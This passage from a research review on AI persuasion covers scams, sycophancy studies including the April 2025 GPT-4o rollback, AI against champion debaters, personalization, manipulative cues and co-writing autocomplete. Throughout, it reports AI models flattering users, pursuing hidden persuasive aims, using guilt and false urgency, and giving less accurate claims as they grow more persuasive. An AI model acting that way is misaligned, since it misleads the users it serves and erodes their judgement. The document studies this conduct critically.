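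All of these tactics are older than language models. That fits the view that known tactics are enough to do serious harm, but it is weak evidence that scammers have found no new ones, because OpenAI has to recognize a scam before it can ban the people running it. A scam that worked in an unfamiliar way would be less likely to appear in its reports.

The largest theft of the year also began with a known trick. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the company's account of the breach at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The hackers started with a fake job interview in June, reached the computers of Binance's wallet engineers over the following months, and took the money on 29 October. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the attack to North Korean hackers,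 who have targeted cryptocurrency companies for years. The target of the fake interview was a technical expert in an industry that had good reason to expect this well-publicized tactic.

Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, reports that the hackers exploited one of the company's internal AI tools, but AI apparently played no part in the persuasion. The case therefore shows that the fake job interview, a well-known trick, can still work, but not whether AI makes it more effective. It also can't show how often the trick fails, because companies seldom announce the fake interviews that their engineers saw through.

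Loss figures don't isolate the effect of AI either, because they don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and victims can rarely tell which kind they faced. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told SecurityBrief that reported losses from investment scams reached $5.7 billion in 2024, and that the true figure is probably higher because many victims of romance scams never report them. Gressel and colleagues cite more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts over four years.

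Even a sharp rise in losses wouldn't show that people had become easier to fool. If scammers made ten times as many attempts and each was half as likely to succeed, there would be five times as many victims, even though people had become harder to fool. To measure resistance, researchers would need to know how many people each scam had reached, but people who delete a scam message rarely report it.

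## Whether people who distrust flattery resist it

A scammer eventually has to ask for something, which people can make a rule of refusing, but a flatterer may ask for nothing. Flattery is one of the few manipulation tactics that almost everyone can name, so it is a good test of whether a tactic still influences people who recognize it.

### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Some got sincere praise, some got praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest got neutral comments. People who got the empty praise were in a better mood, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. They responded much like the people who got sincere praise, but with only about 14 people per group, the study could detect only a large difference between the two.

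In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Eun-Ju Lee (2008) measured people's impressions of a computer and their willingness to follow its suggestions during a trivia game. The players knew that the computer might give wrong answers. Praise improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when it appeared as text with a cartoon character. Praise also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. Here distrust led to resistance, perhaps because the players already had a reason to doubt the answers.

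The best-known experiments on obviously insincere flattery are by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one in which 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The students gave the store both a quick rating and a considered one. According to Lifehacker, they had five seconds for the quick rating and no time limit for the considered one.

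The readers easily saw that the store wanted their money, and they discounted the praise when they had time to think. Their quick ratings stayed more favourable. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the quick ratings were also better at predicting whether people said they would shop there or join the store's club. So people did correct for the flattery, but only in their considered opinion, which had less to do with what they planned to do. (Planning to visit a shop that doesn't exist is still some way from spending money in one.)

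In another of these experiments, people first wrote about either a trait they valued in themselves or one they wanted to change. Flattery affected the quick ratings of the first group less than those of the second. Resistance may therefore depend on how much someone needs the praise as well as on whether they recognize it as flattery. This is a concern with chatbots because people often turn to them after a failure or an argument.

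### How approval trains a flatterer

Imitation training alone should teach a model how to flatter, but it is unclear how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from human text. The evidence about reward training is better. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy at least partly to people's ratings, which reward agreeable answers. If users like agreement slightly more than they should, training on their ratings will favour it, even if nobody wants a flatterer.

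Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

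This gap suggests that training added a lot of agreement to what the models had learned from people. But strangers on the internet have little reason to be nice, and a model that imitated a polite shop assistant would also agree more often than such strangers do.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how quickly training on users' approval can push a model toward sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

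Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April.

Other users soon noticed, and one complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reported hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

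This is good evidence for the optimistic view that people notice a trick, complain and get it stopped. Here that took a few days, in a product that 500 million people used every week. But the trial users had liked the same model, and the public may have noticed the sudden change rather than the flattery itself. Earlier versions flattered people too. To get a neutral chatbot for the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-4o version from November 2024 and had to run its replies through the model again to remove the validation.

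### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

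After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had got criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got agreement.

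People trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rated it and the critical chatbot equally objective, which suggests that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. The misjudgement was greater in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

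Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that criticized them, but did not include a neutral chatbot, so some of the one-point difference may exist because criticism made people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one.

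In a trial with 1,364 people, three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot left participants slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than conversations with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Those with the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average,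 narrowing the gap between opposing sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, so the participants weren't immune to flattery. The moderating effect probably arose because even a biased adviser raised some points they had missed. That should happen more often with an investment than with an argument between friends, where the chatbot knows only one side of the story. Participants also liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, perhaps because they noticed the sycophancy.

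### Whether a warning helps

If people underestimate how much a chatbot flatters them, an obvious remedy is to tell them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with a note that this harms relationships and well-being, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

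Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably made them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give people a false sense of protection.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by almost the same amount, 0.08 or 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The experiment mainly shows that a banner has little effect on anything, and it can't rule out a small benefit. The most optimistic reading of the data is a reduction of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale, which is less than a third of the difference between agreement and criticism in the earlier live chats.

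Two other results suggest that distrust does little to protect people from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but its agreement affected them just as much. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a major drawback of AI and those who didn't.

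### Agreement without compliments

Someone watching for compliments would miss much of the flattery in chatbots' replies. In an example from Stanford University's article, a user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never told him he was right, and it used the kind of language a counsellor might use.

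Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides. The table shows how authentic people found the chatbot on a 7-point scale.

| Tone | Adopts the user's opinion | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
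| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People grew suspicious when the chatbot both praised and agreed with them. When it agreed without praise, it seemed more authentic than the chatbot that gave both sides. The effect is modest (p = .033) and the conversations lasted about six minutes, but it fits the findings of *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), in which ChatGPT users said they recognized sycophancy partly by flattering words. Some then changed ChatGPT's settings or switched to another chatbot.

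Removing compliments from a chatbot's replies may not reduce its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement in a neutral, machine-like tone changed people's judgement as much as agreement in a warm tone. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people enjoyed the chats because of the validation, but their views became more extreme because the chatbot gave them one-sided facts. Someone who learned to discount every compliment would still be missing the facts on the other side.

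*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen without any praise. People tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who worked with an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to give examples that confirmed each person's guess. People who used it became more confident, though few found the rule.

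People can also know about sycophancy in general and still not notice it in the chatbot they are using. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most could not tell the two apart. When interviewers raised the subject, many of the same people described real chatbots that contradicted themselves to agree with the user.

### A flatterer with nothing to sell

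These results weaken the argument that familiar tactics are safer. Flattery is among the most familiar tactics, yet knowing about it seems to change people's opinion of the flatterer more than their own behavior. Familiarity still helps against crude flattery, as it did with GPT-4o, but this gives companies a reason to build models that agree with users without complimenting them.

People who have learned to distrust human flatterers may also need to see a motive before they become suspicious, and Maynard noted that a chatbot has no visible one. Its flattery can still serve a purpose users don't expect. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to choose an investment. When they challenged its recommendation, it apologized and flattered them but kept the recommendation.

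None of these experiments tested whether people resist flattery more when they can see a motive for it. Cheng and colleagues varied whether people thought the adviser was human, but neither adviser had an obvious reason to flatter them. The warning labels described the chatbot's behaviour but not who gained from it.

A better experiment would have people discuss a real conflict with an adviser that either took their side or stayed neutral. Half would believe the adviser was a person and half would know it was a chatbot. Within each group, half would learn that the adviser's employer or maker earns more the longer the conversation lasts. The researchers should record trust, but the main outcome should be whether people had contacted the other person in the conflict a week later.

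If learning about the motive reduced the influence of both the human and the machine adviser, people's distrust would protect them against machines once something triggered it, and requiring companies to disclose how they earn their money could help. If it reduced only the human's influence, the distrust would not transfer to machines. If it lowered trust in both advisers but changed nobody's behaviour, Chan and Sengupta's finding would apply well beyond shopping, and disclosure would be nearly useless.

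Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose agreement makes people feel half a point more in the right than a neutral reply does, and knowing the motive halves that effect. Detecting that reduction for the chatbot alone would take roughly 5,000 people by the usual statistical standards, about twice as many as in the warning-label experiment.

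## What more capable models add to known tactics

The chatbots in the flattery experiments mostly just agreed with people. A more capable model that sets out to change someone's mind might argue better than any human, tailor its arguments to the person, or combine several tactics at once. Researchers have studied skill at arguing most thoroughly, personalization less, and combinations of tactics hardly at all.

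### An AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. As a baseline, some people instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the persuading models to rely on facts and evidence.

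The researchers tried hard to find people who could change opinions more than the AI could. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the baseline, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
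| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the average AI. The best, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

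During the coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but they improved by only 1.0 points, which could easily be chance (p = .20). The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table pools several experiments.)

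The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The capped models made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the uncapped models, or one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation.

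Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive largely because of its claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that it makes in a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The cap also made conversations less enjoyable, so it may not have worked only by reducing the number of claims. However, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as enjoyment did.

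Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. They therefore matched the capped AI with less than half as many claims. If that comparison is fair, a champion debater is more persuasive per claim than the AI. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes more from the number of claims it makes than from rhetorical skill, and coaching can't bring a person who has to type up to that number.

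### Why more claims persuade people

People in these conversations were very bad at noticing false claims. They were barely more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot.

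People here didn't notice the problem at all, whereas in the flattery experiments they could often tell that something was wrong and were influenced anyway. It would be hard for them to do better during the conversation, because checking 37 claims would take more than an hour if each took two minutes.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters, and Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit several explanations. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, as it would for someone reasoning well. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. An AI that exploited this last shortcut could manipulate people using only true statements. Debaters have long tried to win by making more claims than an opponent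 can answer, but an AI can keep producing claims long after a person would tire.

Facts may matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing their aim. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, say it showed that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to produce political action.

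Their own fourth experiment therefore measured donations. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so it too relied on information, though of a more practical kind.

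The donors also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. These included getting people to plan a donation and starting with small commitments, a technique that resembles Cialdini's principle of consistency. The ratings might mean the AI combined tactics better than the professionals did. But people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly, and the researchers warn that the ratings don't show which techniques the AI used.

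### What makes one model more persuasive than another

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked at what makes models persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The average effect was about 9 points. The table shows how much each change to a model added.

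| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Sending the draft reply that a scoring model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with companies' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Training the model to imitate its most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
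| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than what the developer did with it after its initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among companies' own models, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. With the scoring method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a small group with little money might be able to build a highly persuasive model.

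The scoring method also tests the kind of selection that people worry might lead to novel tactics. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it for best-of-N sampling, with at least 12 drafts per turn. In the open models, this selection favoured more of something they already did, adding about one factual claim per conversation, and it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

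Training the open models to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, made them 4.9 points more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. This somewhat supports the view that imitation is the safer kind of training, at least for honesty. The support is limited because the scoring method used only one round of selection, and each draft came from a model following a set strategy. Over repeated rounds, a model free to choose its strategy could move further from ordinary argument.

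The most persuasive settings tended to make models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because models keep adding claims after they have used their good ones.

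The levers study also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personalization. The estimated effect rose from 9.4 points to 15.9, and was 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5 and the share that were inaccurate from 16% to 30%, which means about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that rate holds here, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

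This combined engineering choices, however, not tactics such as guilt followed by false urgency. Each conversation used one of eight strategies, so the study can't show whether mixing them would work better. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. They included moral reframing (arguing from the other person's values) and deep canvassing (the long, personal conversations campaigners have on doorsteps). Models may be bad at these techniques, or the techniques may depend on a human who has taken the trouble to listen.

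The idea that a capable model could overcome people's resistance by using known tactics in sequence therefore remains largely untested on real people. Yue and colleagues saw such sequences only in simulated conversations. The companion apps' farewell messages show that a single well-timed message can have a large effect when the aim is to hold someone's attention rather than change their opinion.

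### How much it helps to know the person

In early studies, personalization seemed to make AI much more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given demographic details about its opponent in a debate, was more persuasive than a human in about two-thirds of trials. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues (2024), in which AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the recipient's psychological profile.

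Later results for personalization are much weaker. The levers study tested three methods, including adding a person's stated reasons to the model's instructions and training the scoring model on their age, gender and politics. On average these added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no method added more than 1 point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which highly customized messages did no better than a single basic argument.

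The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When a personalized AI beats a human debater, it may have won because of what it knew about the person, because it argued better, or both. To isolate the effect of personalization, researchers have to compare the same model with and without that information. There is also less evidence on personalization than public worry suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalized the messages.

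Personalization can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to a different kind of person, and generic appeals. The appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than the generic ones in one of two studies, and the mismatched appeals did worst in both.

A simple model shows what the small average effect could mean. Suppose there are two possible messages, and half of people respond d points better to the first while the other half respond d points better to the second. A persuader who knows nothing about anyone gets the average effect. One who picks the right message for each person with probability p gains

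(p − ½) × d

on top of that. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that the model picked correctly 75% of the time and that people differ very little (d = 1.7). It could equally mean that people differ a lot (d = 8.6) and that the model picked correctly only 55% of the time.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues prefer the first explanation, that people mostly respond to the same messages in similar ways. If they are right, an AI that could imitate ten gifted persuaders would gain little from choosing the right one for each person. If the second explanation is right, better information would help a lot. A companion app with two years of someone's confidences that picked correctly 90% of the time would gain 3.4 points. Age, gender and political party seem like poor clues to which argument will persuade someone, so the second explanation is hard to rule out. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art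 of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Teeny and Matz that separates the kind of personal information an AI has from the strategy it uses to personalize a message. Experiments so far have covered only some of the possibilities.

In the levers study, the comparison group's models had no prior information about the person, but they could still adapt to each reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having that information beforehand, and exclude whatever the AI gained by adapting to the replies.

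Knowing how to appeal to someone emotionally may do even less. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently affect whether they gave. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings about sycophancy likewise changed people's trust without consistently changing their behaviour.

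### More manipulation without more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues set out to make a model manipulative, which was not the aim of the experiments above. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups of participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that had a hidden aim, about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. For one group, the researchers explicitly told the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the other, they gave it the same kind of aim but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

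The explicit instructions exposed people to much more manipulation in the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues. The share of replies with at least one manipulative cue rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. If cues fell at random across replies, a conversation with five replies would have a 37% chance of containing at least one cue without the instructions and an 84% chance with them. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

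The two versions of the AI didn't differ much in their effect on what people believed or did afterwards. On policy, both changed people's views more than the cards did, but neither was clearly more effective than the other. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In the supplement task, it reversed more people's preferences, while the other version was no better than the cards at reversing preferences and worse at strengthening them. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make an AI more successful.

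People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. People may recognize guilt trips and resist them, or the AI may turn to guilt only after people have resisted its other arguments. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that assigns each cue at random.

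Results from one country may also not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States in 22 of the 24 comparisons they tested. Both of the large debating studies concerned British politics, so their figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for other countries.

These findings are a problem for defences that look for familiar tactics. A filter that blocked every guilt trip and false deadline might leave an AI just as good at changing opinions, and someone who had learned to spot emotional language would find little of it in a calm list of 37 claims. Regulators who tested a model by counting manipulative cues could make a similar mistake, because a low count would be poor evidence of how persuasive the model is, and a model with a high count may be unpleasant but ineffective.

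The old tactics may still matter outside the experiments, which mostly measured opinions on policy and low-stakes choices, where facts are useful and people have little reason to feel guilty. Guilt is more useful to a companion app, because its users have a relationship to feel guilty about. Romance scams likewise depend on affection, which statistics are unlikely to win. A sensible defence would therefore pay more attention to factual accuracy where someone is arguing a case, and to emotional pressure where someone has become attached.

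### What limits any persuader

Some researchers accept these results but still doubt that AI persuasion will matter much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a more capable chatbot doesn't remove.

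Participants in experiments are paid and have agreed to talk to someone, but few people may want to do so outside an experiment. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. If those 73 each moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion across all 8,000 would move by about 0.1 points.

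That is a serious obstacle for a campaign that has to take its chatbot to strangers, but a much smaller one for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. By that reasoning, a mediocre persuader in a popular assistant could have more influence than a much better one that few people use.

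People's self-interest may limit AI persuasion more firmly than their attention does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They also argue that most experiments can't test this, because changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant and people often give to charity without being persuaded. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, treats the prediction as one that may well prove false.

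Neither the canvassing experiment nor the romance-baiting experiment settles the question, because donating 21p or installing a harmless app hurts nobody. A direct test would require persuading people to do something that harmed them, which no ethics board should allow. The evidence will probably have to come from fraud, where people do act against their own interests, but nobody knows how many potential victims refused.

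The limit with the best evidence is that the effects fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. The AI still led humans by 1.5 points, about a quarter of its original lead. In the levers study, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect after one month.

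One conversation rarely changes someone's politics for good, roughly as Hugo Mercier's account of human vigilance would predict. But many persuaders need only a short-lived effect. A campaign can reach people in the last week before a vote, and a scammer needs the victim to believe the story only until the transfer goes through. The researchers found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers when they offered the donors another £1 about four and a half months later, but Save the Children still had the money from the first donation.

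Repeated conversations could also make up for fading. Suppose 40% of a conversation's effect remains a month later, the same share fades every month after that, and each new conversation works as well as the first. Someone who talked to the same persuader once a month would then stay about 9 points away from their original view, even just before each new conversation. The real figure is probably lower, because people are likely to tire of the same arguments. No experiment has measured this cumulative effect, which would matter most for a chatbot that people use every day.

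Sceptics can also point to the lack of visible effects. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman persuader, we should expect to see the effects, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, tentatively takes a similar view, but adds that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations, so lack of use alone doesn't explain the lack of visible effects.

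This is reasonable evidence against dramatic effects, such as a large, sudden swing in an election, but weaker evidence against small ones. If a popular assistant moved its users' opinions by two points over a year, pollsters would struggle to separate that shift from the effects of other events, and the conversations that caused it would be private. Simon's earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, also predicts little effect on election results in the near future, but warns of a steady erosion of trust in institutions. That erosion would be just as hard to trace to particular conversations, and casting doubt on institutions was one of the few manipulative cues associated with success in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

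## Whether any AI influence already lies outside the human repertoire

The chatbots that beat champion debaters did so by presenting more facts than a person could type, and the sycophantic ones mostly agreed with people. Human persuaders have always used facts and agreement. Whether AI has already gone beyond the human repertoire depends on whether using a familiar tactic at a volume no person could match counts as new.

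A new arrangement uses known tactics in an order, combination or quantity that no person could manage. A new channel reaches people by a route that no human persuader has had, even if ordinary psychology explains how they respond. A new mechanism influences people in a way that no human persuader has used or could describe.

A tactic falls outside the human repertoire only if it uses a new channel or a new mechanism. A new mechanism is more worrying because nobody can write a warning about a mechanism they can't describe. A public campaign can at least tell people where a new channel is, and it can warn them about the separate parts of a new arrangement of familiar tactics.

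### An assistant that finishes the sentence

Autocomplete is the clearest example of a new channel of influence. It suggests the rest of a sentence while the writer is still deciding how to end it, whereas a human persuader can talk to the writer only before or after they write.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant continued the sentence in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They had to repeat this instruction just before the writer's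 latest sentence because the model otherwise drifted towards the writer's own argument.

People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was laziness, since the people who finished fastest showed the largest effect. But the assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

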